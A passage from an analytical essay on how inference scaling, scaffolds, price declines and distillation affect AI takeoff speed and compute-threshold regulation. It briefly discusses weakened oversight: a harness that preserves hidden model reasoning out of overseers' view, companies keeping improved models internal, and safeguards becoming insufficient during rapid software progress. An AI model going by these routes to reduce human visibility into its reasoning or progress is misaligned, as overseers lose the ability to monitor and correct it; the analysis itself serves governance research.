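But diffusion helps defenders too. A large developer could use its better models to find security flaws before weaker models exploit them, or run more copies than an attacker can afford. Researchers outside the companies can examine a model more closely when they have its parameters, although Pilz and colleagues would rather give trusted researchers controlled access. They also doubt that defence always works, since even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Some dangerous tools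 also don't need much compute. The protein model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

Scaffolds that need a lot of inference should spread capabilities more slowly at first, because anyone who steals a model or downloads an openly released one still has to pay to run it. Ord therefore expects both theft and open release to matter somewhat less. He makes an exception for someone who needs help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons, and can afford to spend heavily on each one. Extra inference makes more models good enough for that person.

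### Software that improves software

AI systems that do AI research can change software much faster than anyone can build chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which better software produces better automated researchers, which improve the software again on existing hardware. If progress kept accelerating, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite a shortage of chips, and safeguards that had been adequate could soon be insufficient.

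A scaffold can start a loop of this kind, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The scaffold was a search program that called the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, so the two together played better than the model alone. DeepMind trained the model to imitate this stronger play, put the improved model back into the search, and repeated the process. Within 36 hours the system was better than the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without the search, the final model played at a professional level. If repeated distillation worked as well for language models, developers could use a scaffold that takes a lot of compute to help train a much stronger model that takes little compute to run.

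Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the wider loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even without more human researchers or compute. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Research effort and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. In their data, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points of capability. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point.

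Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

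A feedback loop that can't sustain itself still amplifies progress. At that rate, a one-point gain would lead to a further 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.3 points. If AI had only doubled productivity, the total would be about 1.4. Critics can therefore fairly argue that better software today brings later systems forward by more than its direct effect, which would offset some of the time Christiano expected to get back.

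The gap between 9% and 15% is also not very reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also leaves out investment in chips and data. Their fuller model adds the strengths of the loops together. The software loop now supplies at most about 0.6 of the total strength needed, so investment would have to supply the remaining 0.4, though it would act more slowly.

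A higher rate of software progress would also lower the threshold. At sixfold a year instead of threefold, it would fall from 15% to 9% if nothing else changed. But the benefit from compute would probably be smaller, as it is with high estimates like those from Llama 3.1, and that would push the threshold back up.

AI probably won't speed up all research equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making inference more efficient and getting more out of an existing model. People concerned about AI risk disagree about these kinds of work. The resulting speedup might be brief, however. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, cutting one's compute to zero only halves the total.

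Research also needs compute for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A review of past algorithmic advances, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest ones needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. That makes an explosion driven by software alone less likely. This argument applies less to scaffolds, because researchers can test a scaffold on an existing model without training a new one.

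### Rules based on training compute

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10^26. MIRI's governance team has proposed a much stricter international agreement. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, lists its limits:

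| Training compute | Rule in the proposed agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Better software weakens any fixed limit on training compute, because developers can build more capable models without crossing it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about two years a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches an older one trained with 10^25. At MIRI's catch-up rates, this would take seven to ten months.

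Extra inference can weaken a training-compute threshold without any new training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with 100 times the threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, those 4 orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of training, close to the 3 in the example. With the same increase in inference, a model trained with just under 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to declare under MIRI's agreement, could perform like one trained with about six times the prohibited amount.

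Ord's example assumes that a model can make good use of that much inference, and he notes that many techniques stop helping well before that point. Ruiloba Portilla thinks these plateaus weaken the objection to thresholds but don't remove it.

In February 2025, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that extra inference could make training-compute thresholds unworkable. By October he thought it only complicated them, since the most capable models would probably still need large amounts of training compute. The February essay also explained that regulators can't simply add inference to the total, because the threshold would then depend on how each person used a model rather than applying to the model itself.

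He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to use large amounts of inference. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would restrict some of the same models. Regulators could also test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, but California's law does not allow this. The Act's threshold also requires oversight only once a developer puts a model on the European market, so it misses models that a company keeps for its own use.

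MIRI's team would also restrict research, including work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on software efficiency can do both, because it lets developers build more capable models within a fixed compute limit and with smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. Someone who relies on compute limits to keep AI safe therefore has a reason to oppose efficiency research even when its immediate result is harmless, though banning research is much harder than counting chips.

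Inference is also harder to monitor than training because it can run in many places at once. Ord expects this to make chip export controls and the monitoring of large data centres less effective. But running an expensive scaffold on a large scale still takes many chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that control over large clusters could let governments respond quickly when large-scale deployment causes harm. Such control would do little to stop someone who needs an expensive system for only a few tasks.

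## How far inference can replace training

In Ord's example, a model stays under a compute threshold by using 10,000 times more inference to replace 1,000 times more training. Riché's hope for a slower takeoff depends on a similar exchange, since his first AI researchers cost 1,000 times as much to run as those that arrive a year later. Since 2021, researchers have measured how much inference it takes to replace training, first in board games and then in language models. They found rates close to the one in Ord's example, but for most tasks the exchange stops working after one or two orders of magnitude (OOM).

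### Curves of equal performance

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude (OOM), the combinations that score 70% on a test form a curve of equal performance. The curve slopes downwards in the middle because a model with less training can reach the same score by using more inference compute on each question. The exchange rate is the steepness of this slope.

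The slope ends in both directions, so the curve is shaped like an L. On the left, the curve turns straight up because the model has had too little training to reach 70% with any amount of extra work. On the right, it runs flat because more training no longer reduces the work that an answer needs. The span is the length of the sloping part, which Villalobos and Atkinson counted as the stretch where the exchange rate is better than 6 to 1. A technique with a rate of 1 and a span of 1 OOM can replace a tenfold increase in training at a favorable rate, but no amount of extra work lets it replace a hundredfold increase.

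### Search and repeated sampling

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reported the first careful measurement, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, pairs a model with a search. Each search examined 64 positions during training. Jones then took models from different points in training and let them search 1 to 512 positions per move on a nine-by-nine board. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about 15 (1.2 OOM), until the search had shrunk to a single position.

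Jones had thought compute during play was much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. On reflection, he thought the difference was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex experiment in 2023 and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depended on how well the model played. For weak players, it took about 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra search to save 1 OOM of training. For near-perfect players, 1.1 OOM of extra search replaced 1.6 OOM of training. At perfect play, search and training could not be traded, because larger networks could not reach that level without search.

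They also studied repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. This is only useful if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Proofs in a formal language and programs with automatic tests are easy to check. When checking is hard, the system has to pick a few candidates to submit and sometimes discards the right one, so further attempts stop helping.

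| Technique | How it works | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | A smaller model learns from more data | 1.2 OOM more | 0.7 OOM less |
| Pruning | The developer removes the least important parameters and retrains | about 1 OOM more | about 1 OOM less |
| Tree search | The system examines more positions before each move | up to 1.6 OOM less | up to 1.6 OOM more |
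| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | The model tries until an answer passes | 3 OOM less | 6 OOM more |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | The system submits a few selected answers | 1 OOM less | 1.45 OOM more |

The sampling figures come from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the estimate of six orders of magnitude, because they had extended the trend over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, scores levelled off even when one correct attempt was enough to solve a problem. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have solutions that are easy to check, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. They had no figure for chain of thought, because models in 2023 either used it or didn't, rather than using more or less of it.

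Combining techniques has limited benefits. Tree search and repeated sampling probably overlap, because both call the model many times. Overtraining and tree search work by different means, and in Hex their spans added up almost fully. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute in most cases, and didn't expect any future combination of similar techniques to span more than 3 or 4 orders of magnitude.

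How much further inference can replace training also depends on how much inference a model already uses. Models in 2023 mostly answered immediately, so the whole gain from longer reasoning was still available to them. A model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers already has part of that gain.

### Measurements on reasoning models

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla measured the trade-off between training and inference in more recent language models. He matched public test results from the company Artificial Analysis, which records how many tokens each model generated, to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by number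 of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this separately for models with different amounts of training compute.

Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off in every half-year of releases examined, although newer models could generally use more tokens before they stopped improving. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

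Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. He may have mistaken the factor of 14 for 1.4 OOM. On the long-document test, he found a difference of about 1 OOM, which is closer to the corrected figure.

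Even the corrected figure is rough. Each group of models covers half an OOM of training compute, so a model from one group could have had anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 OOM more training compute than a model from the other. That alone allows an exchange rate between 0.8 and 2.3. The groups also contain models from different developers, so better data or newer methods may explain some of the difference in tokens. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, the technique with the widest span in the earlier work.

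The trade-off between training and inference also varies by task. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model improved when it reasoned for longer. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from a given proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests.

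His results suggest that inference replaces training less effectively on hard, long tasks than on easier, shorter ones, although he concludes the opposite. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on a hard task, those tokens can't make up for its lack of training. The evidence is limited, because each comparison uses two settings of two models.

Theory gives some support to this reading. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified system that generates several answers and chooses among them with a reward model. In that system, extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the task is easy enough and the reward model is good, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models with well-allocated inference beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems,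 though it adds that such gains depend on the task and on the method of searching or checking. Extra inference may therefore help more on a hard problem with an easily checked answer than on a moderately hard one whose answer nobody can check.

### What a swap does to the number of workers

Suppose a developer trains a model with a tenth of the compute and makes up the difference with longer reasoning. Under Chinchilla scaling, as summarised in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the best model size and the best amount of training data both grow with roughly the square root of training compute. The smaller model therefore has √10 (about 3.16) times fewer parameters, and each token takes 3.16 times less compute to produce. If a task takes 14.4 times as many tokens, it uses 14.4 ÷ 3.16, or about 4.6, times as much inference compute.

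The same hardware can then run 4.6 times fewer workers. If the developer trained the smaller model in the same time as the larger one, it needed a cluster a tenth the size. That cluster can run about 46 times fewer workers than the larger cluster could with the larger model.

| | Corrected figure | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens per task | 14.4 times (1.16 OOM) | 25 times (1.4 OOM) |
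| Cost per token | 3.16 times lower | 3.16 times lower |
| Cost per task | 4.6 times higher | 7.9 times higher |
| Workers on the same hardware | 4.6 times fewer | 7.9 times fewer |
| Workers on a cluster a tenth the size | 46 times fewer | 79 times fewer |

Epoch AI uses a formula that gives the same results. If T is the compute used to train a model and I is the total compute used to run it, output is proportional to I × T^c, where c is the exchange rate. A model trained with a tenth of the compute uses less compute per token, so matching the larger model's output takes 4.6 or 7.9 times as much total running compute, which makes c equal to 0.66 or 0.9. Cutting both T and I tenfold reduces output by a factor of 10^(1 + c), which is again 46 or 79. Epoch AI thought c was around 1, with substantial uncertainty, which would make the reduction a hundredfold.

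This also shows that Ruiloba Portilla's tokens can't be compared directly with the compute that Villalobos and Atkinson measured. Extra inference looks somewhat cheaper in his data than in most of theirs once the lower price per token is included.

The calculation assumes that two systems with the same score on a science test do equally good work. It also assumes that the computing resources needed per token depend only on the number of parameters, and that both models use the hardware equally well. Long reasoning takes extra memory and computation because the model uses its earlier text to generate each new token, so the swap probably requires more resources than calculated. The last row of the table counts only the chips that trained the model, although a developer might rent others.

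Chinchilla scaling is the weakest of these assumptions, since developers now train small models on far more data. If the developer cut training compute only by using less data, each token would take as much compute to generate as before, and each task would take 14.4 times as much. If it cut training compute only by shrinking the model, each task would take just 1.4 times as much. Either choice would probably change how many tokens the model needed.

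Roberts and colleagues found that developers who expect to sample a model many times should choose something close to the second option. They counted 6ND FLOP for training and 2Nk for inference, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. Halving N therefore allows twice as many attempts with the same inference compute. Under a fixed compute budget, the best model was much smaller than Chinchilla scaling recommends and was trained on far more data. Their experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so the result may not hold for large models on work that is hard to check. If it does, developers who rely on inference will also train models that need less compute to run, which reduces the penalty in the table.

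### The same model in different scaffolds

These measurements cover models that write more, search more or make more attempts. A scaffold can also change what a model remembers, which tools it has and how it divides up its work, and these changes may not need more compute.

The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

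| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

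Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the test by more than a quarter. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, where Astra's score was already close to 100%. Maximum effort also cost the least in both harnesses, perhaps because Astra wasted fewer moves.

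OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra.

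Both results may come more from removing a handicap than from clever design, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The improvement also makes oversight harder. Anyone running the test can read the notes that the Standard harness relies on, but the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden from ARC Prize.

Scaffolds also make a large difference on some ordinary tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks such as finding information online and reading files. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one made the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.5.

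The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from planning. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from structure on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate of the fifteen combinations on the harder tasks, and also the cheapest.

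METR found much less benefit from scaffolding. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's own general scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result.

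This is hard to reconcile with the argument in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that Claude Code and Codex produced much of the recent improvement in what AI can do in practice. The discrepancy may be partly because people correct these products as they use them, while METR's agents work alone. METR noted that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there.

The widest comparison uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent tests. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for the test matched the accuracy of a general one at a hundredth of the cost. On tests of scientific programming, a scaffold that made models debug their own code consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost. On GAIA, however, a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.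 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also cite a 2023 study which estimated that one agent scaffold, LATS, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

After allowing for price and choice of test, scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did. In a different comparison, described in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the choice of model explained more. The leaderboard's result depends heavily on its single general scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised ones may work well only on the tests they were built for.

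Some reported differences are also partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so chance could move a single result by about 13 points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several coding harnesses, and only the largest gap in scores was statistically distinguishable from zero, although each harness had its own pattern of failures. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total.

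The big gains seem to come mostly from giving a model something it lacked, such as a memory of its own reasoning or a chance to test its code. Scaffolds that already provide these often produce similar results. A developer with a poor scaffold may therefore be able to improve its results quickly and cheaply, but it can't count on further gains as large.

### The thousandfold premium

In the swap above, replacing 1 OOM of training raises the cost of a task by 0.66 to 0.9 OOM. To reach Riché's full premium of 3 OOM, inference would have to replace 3.3 to 4.6 OOM of training, using roughly 50,000 to 200,000 times as many tokens. Only repeated sampling on tasks whose answers are easy to check has a span close to that, and its span is extrapolated.

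A scaffold could save one year at a smaller premium. If training compute and software together raise effective compute 13.5-fold a year, a year of progress adds 1.13 orders of magnitude. Using about 20 to 40 times as many tokens at inference could replace that gain. Each scaffolded researcher would then cost between 6 and 40 times as much as one a year later, depending on how much of the year's progress went into making the model larger.

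That range weakens the case for a slower takeoff. A tenth of OpenAI's chips would run only 700 AI researchers at a premium of 1,000, but could run between 17,000 and 120,000 at a premium of 6 to 40, far more than the number of people the company employs. Expensive inference would still reduce the number of AI researchers, but not enough to keep their work comparable to the human staff's.

Some scaffolds may improve a model without adding cost. The Provider Adapter made Astra both better and cheaper, and Starace's most accurate combination on the harder tasks was the cheapest one he tested. If a change like that supplied the last missing ability for AI research, the capability would arrive early and at full scale. Riché's argument for welcoming scaffolds therefore applies only to those that gain ability by using large amounts of computation, not to those that simply use a model better.

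Much also depends on which parts of AI research benefit from more inference. A system can try thousands of ways to speed up a program and keep the fastest, so developers could usefully spend far more on inference for that kind of work. Nobody has a quick test for whether a research question is worth a year of effort, so extra attempts at choosing one soon stop helping, and developers would probably have to wait for a better-trained model. The first expensive AI researchers could therefore be very good at making software efficient while still relying on people to decide what to study.

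## Whether costly inference stays costly

Riché's case for scaffolds depends on the first AI systems that do research staying expensive to run while they change the pace of research. They will stop being scarce if the same work gets cheaper, if a developer trains a new model to do directly what the scaffold took many steps to do, or if the developer gets many more chips. The market for AI services provides some evidence on each of these possibilities.

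### The price of a fixed capability

An analyst can measure how fast a capability gets cheaper by picking a test score, finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitting a trend to the prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises the best-known result of this kind, based on prices per token between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50.

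A reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla therefore multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it needed for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests with one overall score. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average across score levels, which favors trends with smaller errors, gives 32,000-fold. That average is so high mostly because of one level, 20 points on the index, whose trend includes OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which had a high price per token and used many tokens. Without that level, the average is 27-fold.

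In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell much more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For repairs to real software, they had so few models that the interval also includes rising costs.

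Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower fall in costs than Epoch AI did. They counted the tokens each model used, their data begins after the first rush of price cuts, and they had nearly ten times as many models per test. Counting tokens can't explain their gap with Ruiloba Portilla, who also did so. The score level probably explains more of that gap. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. Doing a researcher's work would be a new and difficult capability for AI, so the 31-fold figure may be more relevant.

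Some of the fall in prices doesn't let a developer run more copies. When a company cuts its profit margin, customers pay less, but its chips do no more work. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because anyone can serve them. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold of that, which leaves 3.2-fold for better algorithms. Tadepalli points out that this is close to the rate of improvement in pretraining. So a developer with a fixed set of chips could run roughly three times as many copies each year at the same level of ability.

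*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest price decline. It builds a price index like those statistical offices use for computers, covering the list prices of text and code models at all levels of capability and adjusting for quality with benchmark scores. The price per token fell about 40% a year (only 1.7-fold) between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of that fall came in two months when cheap new models appeared, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. Even the lowest prices for fairly strong models fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

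This index also leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task too, but withdrew an earlier result because the data weren't enough to tell whether that price had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

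If the cost of a capability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes for a premium to disappear is

years = log(premium) ÷ log(r)

A 1,000-fold premium lasts about 4.3 years at 5-fold a year, 3 years at 10-fold and 1.8 years at 50-fold.

The same formula shows a problem with Riché's example, in which AI researchers cost 1,000 times as much in 2029 as in 2030. Costs fall that fast only in Ruiloba Portilla's outlier. If costs fall tenfold a year, a scaffold with a 1,000-fold premium brings the capability forward by about three years, and one with a tenfold premium brings it forward by about one year. So the period when AI researchers are costly, and therefore scarce, lasts roughly as long as the preparation time that people lose.

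### The rising cost of the newest capabilities

The best new results are getting more expensive to produce, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, scores rose only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Higher spending explained much less of the progress in mathematics and software.

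Ord argues that this burden will persist because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which makes every later use more expensive. He also estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but considers the evidence for this estimate thin, since it comes from slopes read off a few published charts with no numbers on one axis.

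The reply also applies to Ord's comparison of what successive models cost to run on METR's tasks as their time horizons grew. Every model he included was among the best when it came out, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same ability later became. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

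Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of getting the same work from AI generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues. At 10-fold a year, a job that an AI system could first do for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI now considers its earlier price data poor evidence, because the data left out reasoning models and was probably distorted by models tuned to the tests. It thinks the fall could slow, since very small models may never make good general agents, and cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work.

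Spending on inference can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point about the growth in computation since reasoning models appeared. A model uses more tokens to do a week's work than to answer a question, just as a person would be paid more for the longer task. In another essay, Redwood Research estimates that leading models do tasks at the limit of their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That share has not risen as the models have improved.

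This weakens the hope that the first AI researchers will be expensive. At 3% of human cost, a scaffold would have to multiply inference costs by more than 30 before the system cost as much as the person it replaced. The 3% figure does make the models look cheaper than they are, because at that limit they fail half the time and somebody has to check which attempts failed. It also comes from tasks with a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

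The two trends are consistent if each new capability starts out expensive and then gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the cost of a record result rises at least that fast, a developer can afford no more of its best results each year than it could the year before. But the same budget buys 15 to 40 times as many results that match last year's best. The most capable systems could therefore stay scarce for years while slightly weaker ones became plentiful. The speed of takeoff would then depend on whether those slightly weaker systems could already do most AI research.

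### Training a model to imitate its own search

Distillation can also remove a scaffold's extra cost. AlphaGo Zero, which learned to imitate its own search, is an extreme example. Ord describes its training in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other with the help of the search. DeepMind then trained the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search had produced, and its predictions of who would win closer to the actual results.

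After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could no longer learn anything useful from its own search. Its rating was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a human professional.

Distillation reduced the compute needed for professional play by a factor of thousands, but the best play still needed the search. In this rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the network alone would be expected to beat the full system about once in 200,000 games. The network's rating was also well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol. If language models behave in the same way, distillation will greatly reduce the compute needed for each level of ability soon after it appears, but there will still be a higher level that needs more compute.

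Ord thinks that if a developer ran the same loop with a language model, each round might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs. He lists many ways the loop could fail. The gains might stop after a few rounds, each new model might need many more parameters, or the engineering might take years.

Ord also worries that if a company kept its improved models for its own use, the public and policymakers could not try them, and their views on what regulation was reasonable would not change. The eventual release would then come as a bigger shock. Outsiders also could not tell whether progress had sped up, so they would not know whether to take emergency measures. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their models can do and what the companies plan to do next. Such a loop would also remove one of the main benefits he saw in expensive AI, the chance to show it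 to governments early.

For language models, the evidence is much better for a single round of distillation than for a loop. When Ord wrote in February 2025, some people speculated that OpenAI had trained o3 on many runs of o1. A year later, Epoch AI described training smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones as a leading cause of falling prices. It also noted that models were learning to reason more briefly, as Anthropic's Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of a loop. He found that the conditions for one were in place, because models had become small and cheap enough to produce training data in bulk, but he could not tell from public data whether any developer was running one.

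A single round of distillation is enough to remove most of the extra cost of a scaffold. Price trends already include this effect, because they track the cheapest model at each level of capability, and many of those models are distilled. Adding a further allowance for ordinary distillation to a forecast of a tenfold yearly fall would therefore count it twice. But a working loop of repeated rounds could make costs fall faster than they ever have.

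### How developers divide their compute

Riché counted only the copies that a developer can run on its training cluster. Whether this omission is serious depends on how much computing power developers keep for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the apparent coincidence that a year of inference at OpenAI took about as much computation as training a model. OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while models of the time were trained on about 10 trillion, and a training token takes three times as much computation as a generated one.

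The explanation is that a developer can trade one for the other. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and each tenfold increase in training allows a tenfold cut in inference. By training with 10 units, it can serve the same customers just as well with 10 units of inference. Its total falls from 101 units to 20. More generally, if α orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference can replace β OOM of training, the cheapest plan is

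training's share of compute = α ÷ (α + β)

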